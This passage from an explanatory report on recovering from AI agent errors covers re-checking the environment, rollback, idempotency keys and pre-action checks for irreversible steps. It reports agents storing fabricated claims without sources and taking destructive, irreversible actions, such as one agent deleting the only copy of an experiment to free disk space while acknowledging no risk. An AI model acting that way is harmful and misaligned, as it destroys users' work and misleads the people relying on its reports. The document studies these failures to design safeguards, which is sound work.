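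An agent can correct a false belief about its environment most directly by checking the environment again. In the terminal run where GPT-5 built a website in the wrong folder, a command to print the current folder would have exposed the error 21 steps sooner. Wang and colleagues cite a harness that updates its record of the task only with facts it has checked this way. The harness improved results on terminal and desktop tasks. The method fails if the environment returns wrong information. In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible.

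Source records work best against fabrication. A rule against storing claims without a source would have been the most direct control in 20 of the 95 runs, more than any other method. Evidence from *Manufactured Confidence* also supports recording whether anyone has verified a fact. However, a page the agent misread still counts as a source, so someone may have to reread it.

The independent reviewer's 74% is an upper estimate because it assumes that the reviewer would recognise the evidence the agents overlooked. In tests, model judges often failed to do this. The figure is a better indication of how often useful evidence was available.

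A person asked to approve an action has the authority to stop it, but people can miss silent errors too. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran general checks that did not test for the likely faults. A request for approval is more useful if it includes the evidence for the action as well as the agent's description of it. Frequent requests also take up people's time and attention.

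### Returning to an earlier state

Rollback can remove errors from several steps at once, but the restored agent also needs information about why its last attempt failed. Otherwise it has the same information as before and may make the same choice. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool that returns it to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. *AgentRewind* (2026) similarly keeps a memory of the failed attempt, and restores the agent's context and environment together so that they match.

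These designs do not solve the problem of deciding when to go back. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) found that desktop agents lacked both the tendency and the ability to recover without help. Accurate recovery by a model raised their success rate, but according to the paper, inaccurate recovery can take a run further off course.

Rollback also restores only the state the system has saved. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's beliefs, which a harness can always reset by cutting back the context, from changes to the outside world, which it may be unable to undo. In the renamed-account case, resetting the agent would have left the colleague's name on the wrong account. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, describes rollback as the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and undoing outside effects as rarer still.

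Restoring an agent to a saved state can make it repeat an action that affects the outside world. If it paid for a flight after the last save, it won't remember the payment and may pay again. It may also pay twice without being restored, if the confirmation of the first payment is lost. Wang and colleagues report that in one benchmark, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

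Ordinary software avoids such duplicates by attaching a unique key to each request, so the service can detect repeats. This is harder with an agent because the model may word the request differently when it writes it again, and a key based on the original wording may then not match. The harness therefore has to store the original key and reuse it, or check with the service whether the first request went through. In another benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, putting a key on every request that changed data cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

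### Why irreversible actions need checks beforehand

In planning research, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions can restore the state that existed before it, as *POLAR* (2026) explains. Renaming an account is reversible because the agent can change the name back. Sending a password to the wrong person is irreversible, although changing the password may limit the damage.

Dokme and colleagues examined 30 runs to find when errors became impossible to repair. They could identify the exact moment for nine errors, and in all nine it was when the agent took the wrong action. Another 14 errors were still repairable at the end of the run. In the three-state model, each of the nine errors took its run directly from clean to failed, so even perfect detection and repair afterwards could not have saved it.

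Suppose an agent sends 1,000 messages, ten of them to the wrong person. A check after sending would be too late to prevent those errors, even if it found all ten. A check before sending, with the same error rates as the verifier above, would stop eight. It would also hold up about 50 correctly addressed messages, so it makes most sense where a message to the wrong person would do serious harm.

Agents don't reliably recognise such moments. Of the 65 unsafe actions Rahman and colleagues found in their sample, 75% were irreversible, and the agent acknowledged no risk in 97%. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still counted as a success. Such cases were rare. Between 3 and 14 successful runs included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model judged them.

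A harness can make some of these actions safer by delaying them. It can hold outgoing messages and payments in a queue until the checks are complete, or move files to a temporary folder before deleting them. The check must cover the exact action the harness will carry out, so if the agent changes the recipient or amount after approval, the action needs approval again.

The check can be simple. In the run where an agent sent Mark's password to Mike, the chat window still showed the conversation with Mike. A program that compared the name in that window with the intended recipient could have stopped the message without evaluating the agent's reasoning.
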